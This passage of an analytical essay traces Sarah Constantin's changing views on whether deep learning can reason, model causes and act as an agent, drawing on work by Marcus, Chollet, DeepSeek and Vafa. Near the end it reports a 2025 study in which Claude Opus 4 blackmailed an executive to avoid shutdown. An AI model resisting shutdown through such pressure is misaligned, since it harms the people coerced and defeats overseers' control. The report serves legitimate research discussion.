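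Constantin's readers also argued about what would count as a machine that reasons. One comment under *Distinctions in Types of Thought* gave the example of a network that answered questions about pictures, such as what shape the red thing is. A reply pointed out that its designers had given it the programs for computing the answers as well as the answers, so it had "learned to do pattern-recognition on examples of reasoning", whereas people never see the procedures running in other people's brains. A further comment called this "weaseling out of the evidence", because the network had still learned to produce exact answers. The reply is fair to that network, and it matches Constantin's view that classic planning programs do not reason because programmers supply their procedures. It also implies that a later system could count as reasoning if it learned to do so without anyone supplying the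 procedures.

### Marcus, Lake and Chollet

Marcus published his critique eleven months after "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet". Like Constantin, he used "all men are mortal" as an example of knowledge that deep learning handles badly. The sentence is a stock example in logic, and Marcus was extending arguments from his own earlier work, so the overlap is no sign that either borrowed from the other. One reader noticed the similarity and suggested that Constantin could help Marcus and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum reach a more philosophical audience.

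Tenenbaum co-wrote *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which contrasts recognising patterns with building models that explain them. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid. A child watching someone play a new video game assumes that the character wants rewards and avoids harm, and can infer from this which objects are good. Such knowledge lets children learn from very few examples. Lake and colleagues also partly explained effortful thinking, which Constantin left mysterious. People use both planning with a model, which is flexible but slow, and habits learned from rewards, which are fast but rigid. This corresponds fairly well to her distinction between effortful and effortless thinking, and it makes effort look like a demanding computation rather than a special power.

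François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made the boldest claim. In *The limitations of deep learning* (Chollet, 2017), he wrote that no amount of data would enable a deep learning model to reason, write programs or plan far ahead. He saw a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that works only on inputs close to its training examples, which he called "local generalization". He contrasted this with the "extreme generalization" people manage, as when engineers use physics to land a rocket on the moon after one or a few trials instead of millions.

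| Critic | What was missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | Stable concepts and deliberate reasoning | A better understanding of both; no design of her own |
| Marcus | Operations over variables; reliable answers far from the training data | Deep learning combined with symbol manipulation, plus ideas from child psychology |
| Lake and colleagues | Explanatory models learned from little data | Early knowledge of physics and psychology, reusable parts, and neural networks joined to structured models |
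| Chollet | Reasoning, planning and extreme generalization | Systems that learn modular programs |

Lake and colleagues were the least opposed to deep learning, because they thought future networks might acquire the missing abilities. Chollet's claim has proved the least accurate. He said that even millions of examples would not be enough to train a model to write a software product's code from its description, which language models now do routinely. Constantin was more careful, and wrote only that machines were not yet thinking the way people do.

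### GPT-2 and inattentive readers

In 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. Constantin found that the published samples, which OpenAI had hand-picked, looked entirely normal when she skimmed them but did not make sense when she concentrated. In one sample, a press release, scientists named some unicorns after their "distinctive horn", but the unicorns had four horns in the next sentence. In another, a fantasy battle, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human only with "humans on autopilot", and connected this with her 2017 hypothesis that machines could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning.

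A few of Constantin's acquaintances could not find anything wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws, so by her own evidence, trying hard was not always enough. Inconsistent text also has possible causes other than a missing kind of attention. A model may be too small, or have been trained on too little text, to stay consistent about how many horns a unicorn has. Later models, trained in much the same way on a far larger scale, rarely make mistakes this crude, so scaling reduced this sort of error more than her hypothesis suggested it would.

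### Reasoning in writing

Apart from the gains from scaling, language models did better on many problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, and adding "think step by step" to a question could help considerably. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the whole network for each token and then adds that token to its input. A ten-token answer therefore takes about ten passes through the network. Writing 5,000 tokens of working first adds about 5,000 passes and lets the model use its intermediate results. This resembles effortful thought in at least two ways: it takes more work, and it puts the steps into words.

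Laboratories then trained models to reason this way by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. In a simple version, each attempt changes a weight w in proportion to

(R − b) × ∂ log P(attempt)/∂w,

where P is the probability the model gave to that attempt, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, b is 0.25. Each successful attempt then counts 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure counts −0.25 and becomes less likely.

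In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported applying such training to a model called R1-Zero, without giving it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This largely answers the complaint about the network that learned from ready-made programs. R1-Zero had already read a great deal of human reasoning in ordinary text, as human students also have.

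No part of this procedure is designed to make a model aware in Constantin's sense. Either reasoning does not require awareness, or awareness can arise without being designed. Either way, machines' apparent lack of awareness is no longer a good reason to expect them to reason badly.

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, made this harder to dispute. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human graders checked the arguments as well as the answers, so text that only sounded right, like GPT-2's, would have scored almost nothing.

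Success of this kind may not carry over evenly to other work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can easily check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Scientific research also requires judging which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and models get much less training in that. Constantin treated deliberate reasoning as one ability that machines lacked, but a machine may reason well about some problems and much less well about others.

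### Major or minor advances

Constantin's yardstick ranked backpropagation as a major advance and the LSTM as a minor one. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in June 2017, four months after her first essay. It represents each word as a list of numbers and updates that list with a weighted average of information from other words. The weight that word i gives to word j is

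exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes for each word, and the sum runs over all the words it can draw on. Engineers call this "attention", though it has little to do with the effort that James described. It lets a word draw directly on any earlier one, and hardware can process all the words of a training text at once.

By Constantin's standard, the transformer is a minor advance, since it is a new arrangement of a network that still learns by backpropagation. It has replaced the LSTM for many tasks. The neural Turing machine, already on her list of minor advances, used a weighting similar to the transformer's to read from its memory.

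Reasoning training is harder to classify because it changes how a model learns and how long it works on a problem but leaves the design of its network the same. Chollet considers the change enormous. In a later edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he reports that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their score on his original ARC puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000. He saw the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in these results, although he still expects AI to need program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit a few examples.

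Reasoning training might be a major advance if judged by its effects. But Constantin's examples suggest that she was ranking ideas, and the ideas behind reasoning training were mostly old. Researchers had used this kind of reinforcement learning since the early 1990s, and it adjusts the weights by backpropagation. By that standard, reasoning training probably belongs with the LSTM.

She was therefore right to doubt the people who expected strong AI without even minor advances, at least in the sense that progress has relied on two. She also doubted, more broadly, that step-by-step changes to deep learning would be enough. That doubt looks much weaker now that two such changes and a great deal of computing have brought models to gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. If systems of this kind reach strong AI, her claim that it requires a "conceptual breakthrough" will be right only if the term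 is read loosely enough to include the transformer, rather than strictly, as an advance comparable to backpropagation.

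## Causal models, agency and Constantin's change of mind

In her January 2017 survey, Constantin described a video of a program playing Breakout, the Atari game in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The program had found the excellent strategy of tunneling through the bricks so that the ball bounced around behind the wall. But its paddle jerked about and did not wait where the ball would land, so she concluded that the program did not know the law of reflection. She called this "creative" learning but not "conceptual" learning.

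A player who knows the law can work out the landing point early. Suppose the court is 100 units wide, and the ball is 80 units from the left wall and 60 above the paddle, moving right and down at equal speeds. Without a right wall, it would land 140 units from the left wall. Instead it bounces off the right wall at 100 and travels the remaining 40 units back, so it lands at 60.

Her inference from the jerky paddle is weak. The program scored by breaking bricks and lost no points for needless movement, so the paddle could be jerky even if the program could predict where the ball would land. A better test is to change the game but keep the law of reflection.

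In October 2017, Constantin compared the inverse-square law of gravitation with an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the frequencies of short word sequences. Both make predictions, but the law is also an explanation, because its variables correspond to masses and distances in the world. She guessed that a model's size probably has something to do with whether people can interpret it. The law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², fits on one line, while a three-word model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has up to a trillion entries.

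But size leaves out much of what makes the law useful. Anyone who knows it can say that doubling the distance would cut the force to a quarter, even if nobody has ever seen a planet at that distance.

### Predicting and intervening

Predicting what will happen is different from predicting what would happen if someone changed something. *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses the example of Mr Jones, whose decision to turn on his sprinkler affects how green his grass becomes. Suppose half of all weeks are dry, and Jones waters in 80% of dry weeks and 20% of wet ones. In dry weeks the grass is green 50% of the time with watering and 10% without. In wet weeks the figures are 90% and 80%.

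| | Green grass in the weeks when Jones happened to do this | Green grass if he did this every week |
|---|---|---|
| Watering | 58% | 70% |
| No watering | 66% | 45% |

The left column shows what to expect after seeing the sprinkler on. Four-fifths of the watered weeks are dry, so the figure is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The right column shows what to expect if you turn the sprinkler on yourself, with dry and wet weeks counted equally. Someone who learned only the left column would predict the grass correctly but still give Jones bad advice, because in that column watering appears to harm the lawn.

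An experiment would settle the matter because, as *Discovering Agents* explains, researchers can find out whether one variable affects another by intervening on the first. But an observer who recorded the weather, and knew that it influenced both Jones and the grass, could calculate the right column without touching the sprinkler. Passive data can therefore help in learning causes, but they require some knowledge of what affects what.

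### Breakout with the pieces moved

In June 2017 a team at the company Vicarious ran the sort of test needed to follow up the Breakout video. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained systems on Breakout and then tested them on variations of the game without further training. Their system, the Schema Network, learned from data how objects affect one another, and reasoned backwards from a goal to the events that would bring it about. It learned faster and transferred better than two deep learning systems, including one designed to reuse skills across tasks.

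This supports Constantin's suspicion about the game-playing programs of the time. But the Schema Network received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, so the result does not show how a machine could get from pixels to causes. The designers had already done the step she considered hardest, working out what objects there are.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Eight years later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to her contrast between gravitation and word prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. The team wanted to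 know whether the transformer had learned Newton's forces as well as how to predict orbits.

They trained the model a little further on a new task and checked how it extrapolated. In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the *state*, which determines their later motion. A model organised around the state should easily learn simple functions of it. The team tried 100 such functions. The transformer often gave different outputs for orbits in very similar states, and similar outputs for orbits in very different ones.

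They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave Newton's law every time.

The force test is harder than it looks. For a planet of mass m orbiting a star of mass M, Newton's laws give

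ma = GMm/r², so a = GM/r².

The planet's mass, m, cancels out of its equation of motion, so the model can infer almost nothing about m from the orbit, yet it needs m to calculate the force. The comparison model was given the masses, but the transformer was given only positions, so it couldn't have calculated the force reliably even with a perfect grasp of mechanics. The missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, though, because force falls with distance whatever the masses are.

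Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. They then gave it small new tasks that depended on the position of the pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.708 for a transformer with no previous training. It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.843 for the other transformer. Further tests suggested that models tend to treat boards as the same if they allow the same next moves. This makes sense for a system trained only to predict the next move, but it loses information that other tasks need.

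These were small models, each trained on one kind of data, so the results do not transfer directly to language models, but they do show that excellent prediction is poor evidence of a causal model.

### Two positions or a hundred

In February 2026, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, a model cannot work out the distance between two points, let alone the force.

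Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that the model would learn to recover from its mistakes. They also fixed GM at 1 for every orbit, which removed the problem of the unknown masses. They varied how many past positions the model received, and measured how accurately a linear formula could predict various quantities from the model's internal activity.

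| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history the model was closer to Kepler, and with a short one it was closer to Newton. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends that path according to the force. Two positions and the force are therefore enough to predict the next position. The same equation slightly weakens the evidence, because anyone can estimate the force by adding and subtracting three successive positions. Any model that predicts well from two positions will contain something close to the force, whether or not the model uses that quantity as a force.

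The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour it. Its weakness should appear when something disturbs the planet. If a planet is in a circular orbit with radius 1 and speed 1, and a rocket raises its speed by 10%, it travels out to a distance of about 1.53 before turning back. A model that computes forces needs only the new velocity, but one that fits a curve to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

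Kepler's ellipse is also easy to interpret and about as compact as Newton's law, so the number of parameters, which Constantin had suggested as a criterion, would not distinguish the two. Asking what happens after a push would distinguish them.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent needs causal knowledge more than a predictor does, because it has to choose what to do. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to achieve a broad enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices.

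To see how the proof works, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and that an agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, opening the door more than k times or at most k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so it prefers "more than k" when k is low and switches when k is around 70. The switching point reveals the probability. An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need to know this probability. Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown that an agent which adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

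Both theorems describe idealised agents. The 2025 result assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and does well on nearly every goal of a given complexity, which no real system does. It also does not establish how the agent stores its model. Still, it supports Constantin's view that general agency requires knowledge of consequences. It undermines the inference that somebody must first understand how to build that knowledge in, because training that produces an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals also produces the model.

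### "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer"

These requirements are central to Constantin's April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which explains why she did not expect advanced AI to kill everyone. She accepted that aligning a powerful AI with human interests would be hard, but thought that AI capable of real agency was a long way off. She believed researchers did not know how to give machines adequate world models, causal reasoning, or goals that survive a change of ontology.

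The causal part of her argument was that agency "requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), a philosophical article, similarly treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of an agent. A robot could learn about consequences by acting on the world, but Constantin expected little investment in such robots.

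Her argument about ontology extends the earlier one about percepts. She pointed out that a chess engine trained on one format for representing the game could not generally transfer its knowledge to another. If it knows a piece only as a symbol in the first format, its goal of capturing that piece means nothing once the input is a photograph of a board. An agent in the real world will sometimes learn that its basic categories were wrong, and it will not pursue its goals for long if it cannot restate them in better categories.

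Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader accepted that robots might attract little money but asked why video games could not supply the data instead. A program that plays a game acts constantly and sees the results, at very little cost. This is a strong reply to the claim that machines would lack data about interventions. But machines may not be able to apply what they learn in a game outside it, as the Atari programs had failed to do. The essay also seems to have undervalued text as a source, since much of it consists of people reporting what they changed and what happened next.

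Another reader said it is easy to connect a chess program to a vision network and have it play from pictures. Someone replied that this produces two systems joined by human-written translation code, and that the chess program itself still couldn't read an image. That is true, but it matters less if the combined system can pursue the same goal from either pictures or the chess program's usual input.

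Commenters also disagreed about whether an AI might become an agent as soon as a prompt required it. One thought it might, and another replied that a task that requires agency does not give a system that ability, and that a system without it would fail. The first commenter then clarified that future systems might already have the ability but not be using it. Outsiders might not be able to tell, so the commenter argued that it would be safer to act as if general AI were close.

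One reader made the most damaging objection to the essay's title without disputing its technical claims. The reader wrote that even if they shared Constantin's view that alignment is very hard and general AI distant, they would probably still be very worried. A long timeline gives researchers more time but does not make the problem easier. Part of Constantin's answer was that she expected the missing advances to come from a few "maverick dreamer types" rather than from the many engineers improving neural networks, and that it might be feasible to persuade those few people to hold back.

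### Why she changed her mind

Constantin abandoned that answer in *Rethinking AI*, published around the start of June 2024. She wrote that the 2023 essay had rested mostly on her doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, a doubt she no longer held. She now expected the industry to create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are" sooner or later.

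Most of Constantin's reasons for changing her mind concerned money and people, and she gave hardly any new evidence about what neural networks learn. She had thought AI-trained robots made no business sense, because they could not compete on price with conventional ones and chatbots were an easier way to make money. Then Figure AI raised $675 million for robots, and Skild reportedly raised nearly $300 million for a robotics model. She had also assumed departing from the dominant methods would ruin a researcher's career. But Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build general AI.

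She concluded from these cases that individuals may be lazy, conformist or short-sighted, but the groups that work effectively tend to win when there is a great deal of money to be made from building the most powerful technology. Difficulty, expense and strangeness are then only temporary obstacles. She had also believed that anyone insightful enough to see beyond scaling would recognise superintelligence as a terrible idea, but she had since met people who seemed to have that insight and still wanted to build it.

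Such reasons make it more likely that someone will look for a missing ingredient, but they don't show that it is easy to find. Drug discovery, her own comparison from 2017, illustrates this, because drug companies also had strong incentives and large budgets.

Her change of mind is also compatible with much of what she wrote in 2017. She claimed then that strong AI would need a conceptual breakthrough, and in 2024 she still wrote of people who could take AI beyond what "blind" scaling offered. She mainly changed her estimate of how many capable people would try and how easily they would get funding.

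She still believed that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She wrote that a language model trained only on digital data that is public or for sale would not invent molecular nanotechnology, because papers and manuals leave out too much for a design to work the first time. She also offered to bet that no version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, would replace *in vitro* experiments, which test a substance outside a living organism. Specifically, she did not believe any drug would reach clinical trials without such an experiment before animal testing.

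The bet is precise, since a single drug could make her lose it, but winning it would prove little about AI. Laboratory tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, so companies would have good reason to run them even if a program's predictions were nearly always right.

### Agency and experiments in 2026

Constantin's other remaining doubt was about agency, which she admitted she did not fully understand. She thought humans and other mammals clearly had it, and that it might include awareness of one's own existence. An AI might need this awareness before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources. She did not believe any 2024 model had it.

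Whether a system counts as an agent depends a good deal on the definition. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that is the ideal size for slowing the water in a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. Coding agents built on language models qualify, at least within their tasks, because they run a program, read the error message and try something else.

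Persistence has improved quickly as well. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that the length of software tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies sometimes exaggerate how independently agents work. When Google presented an operating system that a few dozen agents had built for about $900, critics said its claim to have used a single prompt was misleading. Even so, it is now hard to maintain that nobody knows how to build machines that pursue goals coherently for any length of time.

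Some evidence also bears on self-protection. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned from emails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and a model might be imitating stories about threatened machines. The result shows that a model can act to preserve itself, but not that it is aware of its own existence or that it would keep trying over months as circumstances changed. Evidence that models protect themselves "robustly", to use Constantin's word, is still scarce.

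Constantin has become enthusiastic about using these systems. In *Getting Back To It*, a post from around late February 2026, she described building a diary app and a contacts database with the coding agent Claude Code. She was unsure whether the underlying model or the "harness", meaning the prompts and software around it, mattered more. It is similarly unclear how much each contributes to agency. A language model can stray from its task when the text it is working from grows too long, but a harness that stores notes and restarts the model can keep the system on task for much longer.

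She also wrote that she had mostly stopped making high-level predictions about AI because keeping up with the present was hard enough. She was still interested in physical experiments, however. She expected AI to exhaust artificial benchmarks and then need "some kind of real-world ground truth" to keep improving. Proof checkers and compilers already provide this for mathematics and programming, but natural science might require solving problems in a real physical environment.

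"AI scientists" that propose experiments, run them automatically, analyse the data and start again would provide such an environment. Constantin thought they were probably not yet working at scale, and expected the first clear examples in 2026 or 2027, at least as demonstrations. She considered biological screening the most suitable field. Progress there may still be slower than in software, since a cell culture can take days to produce a result, while a compiler reports an error within seconds.
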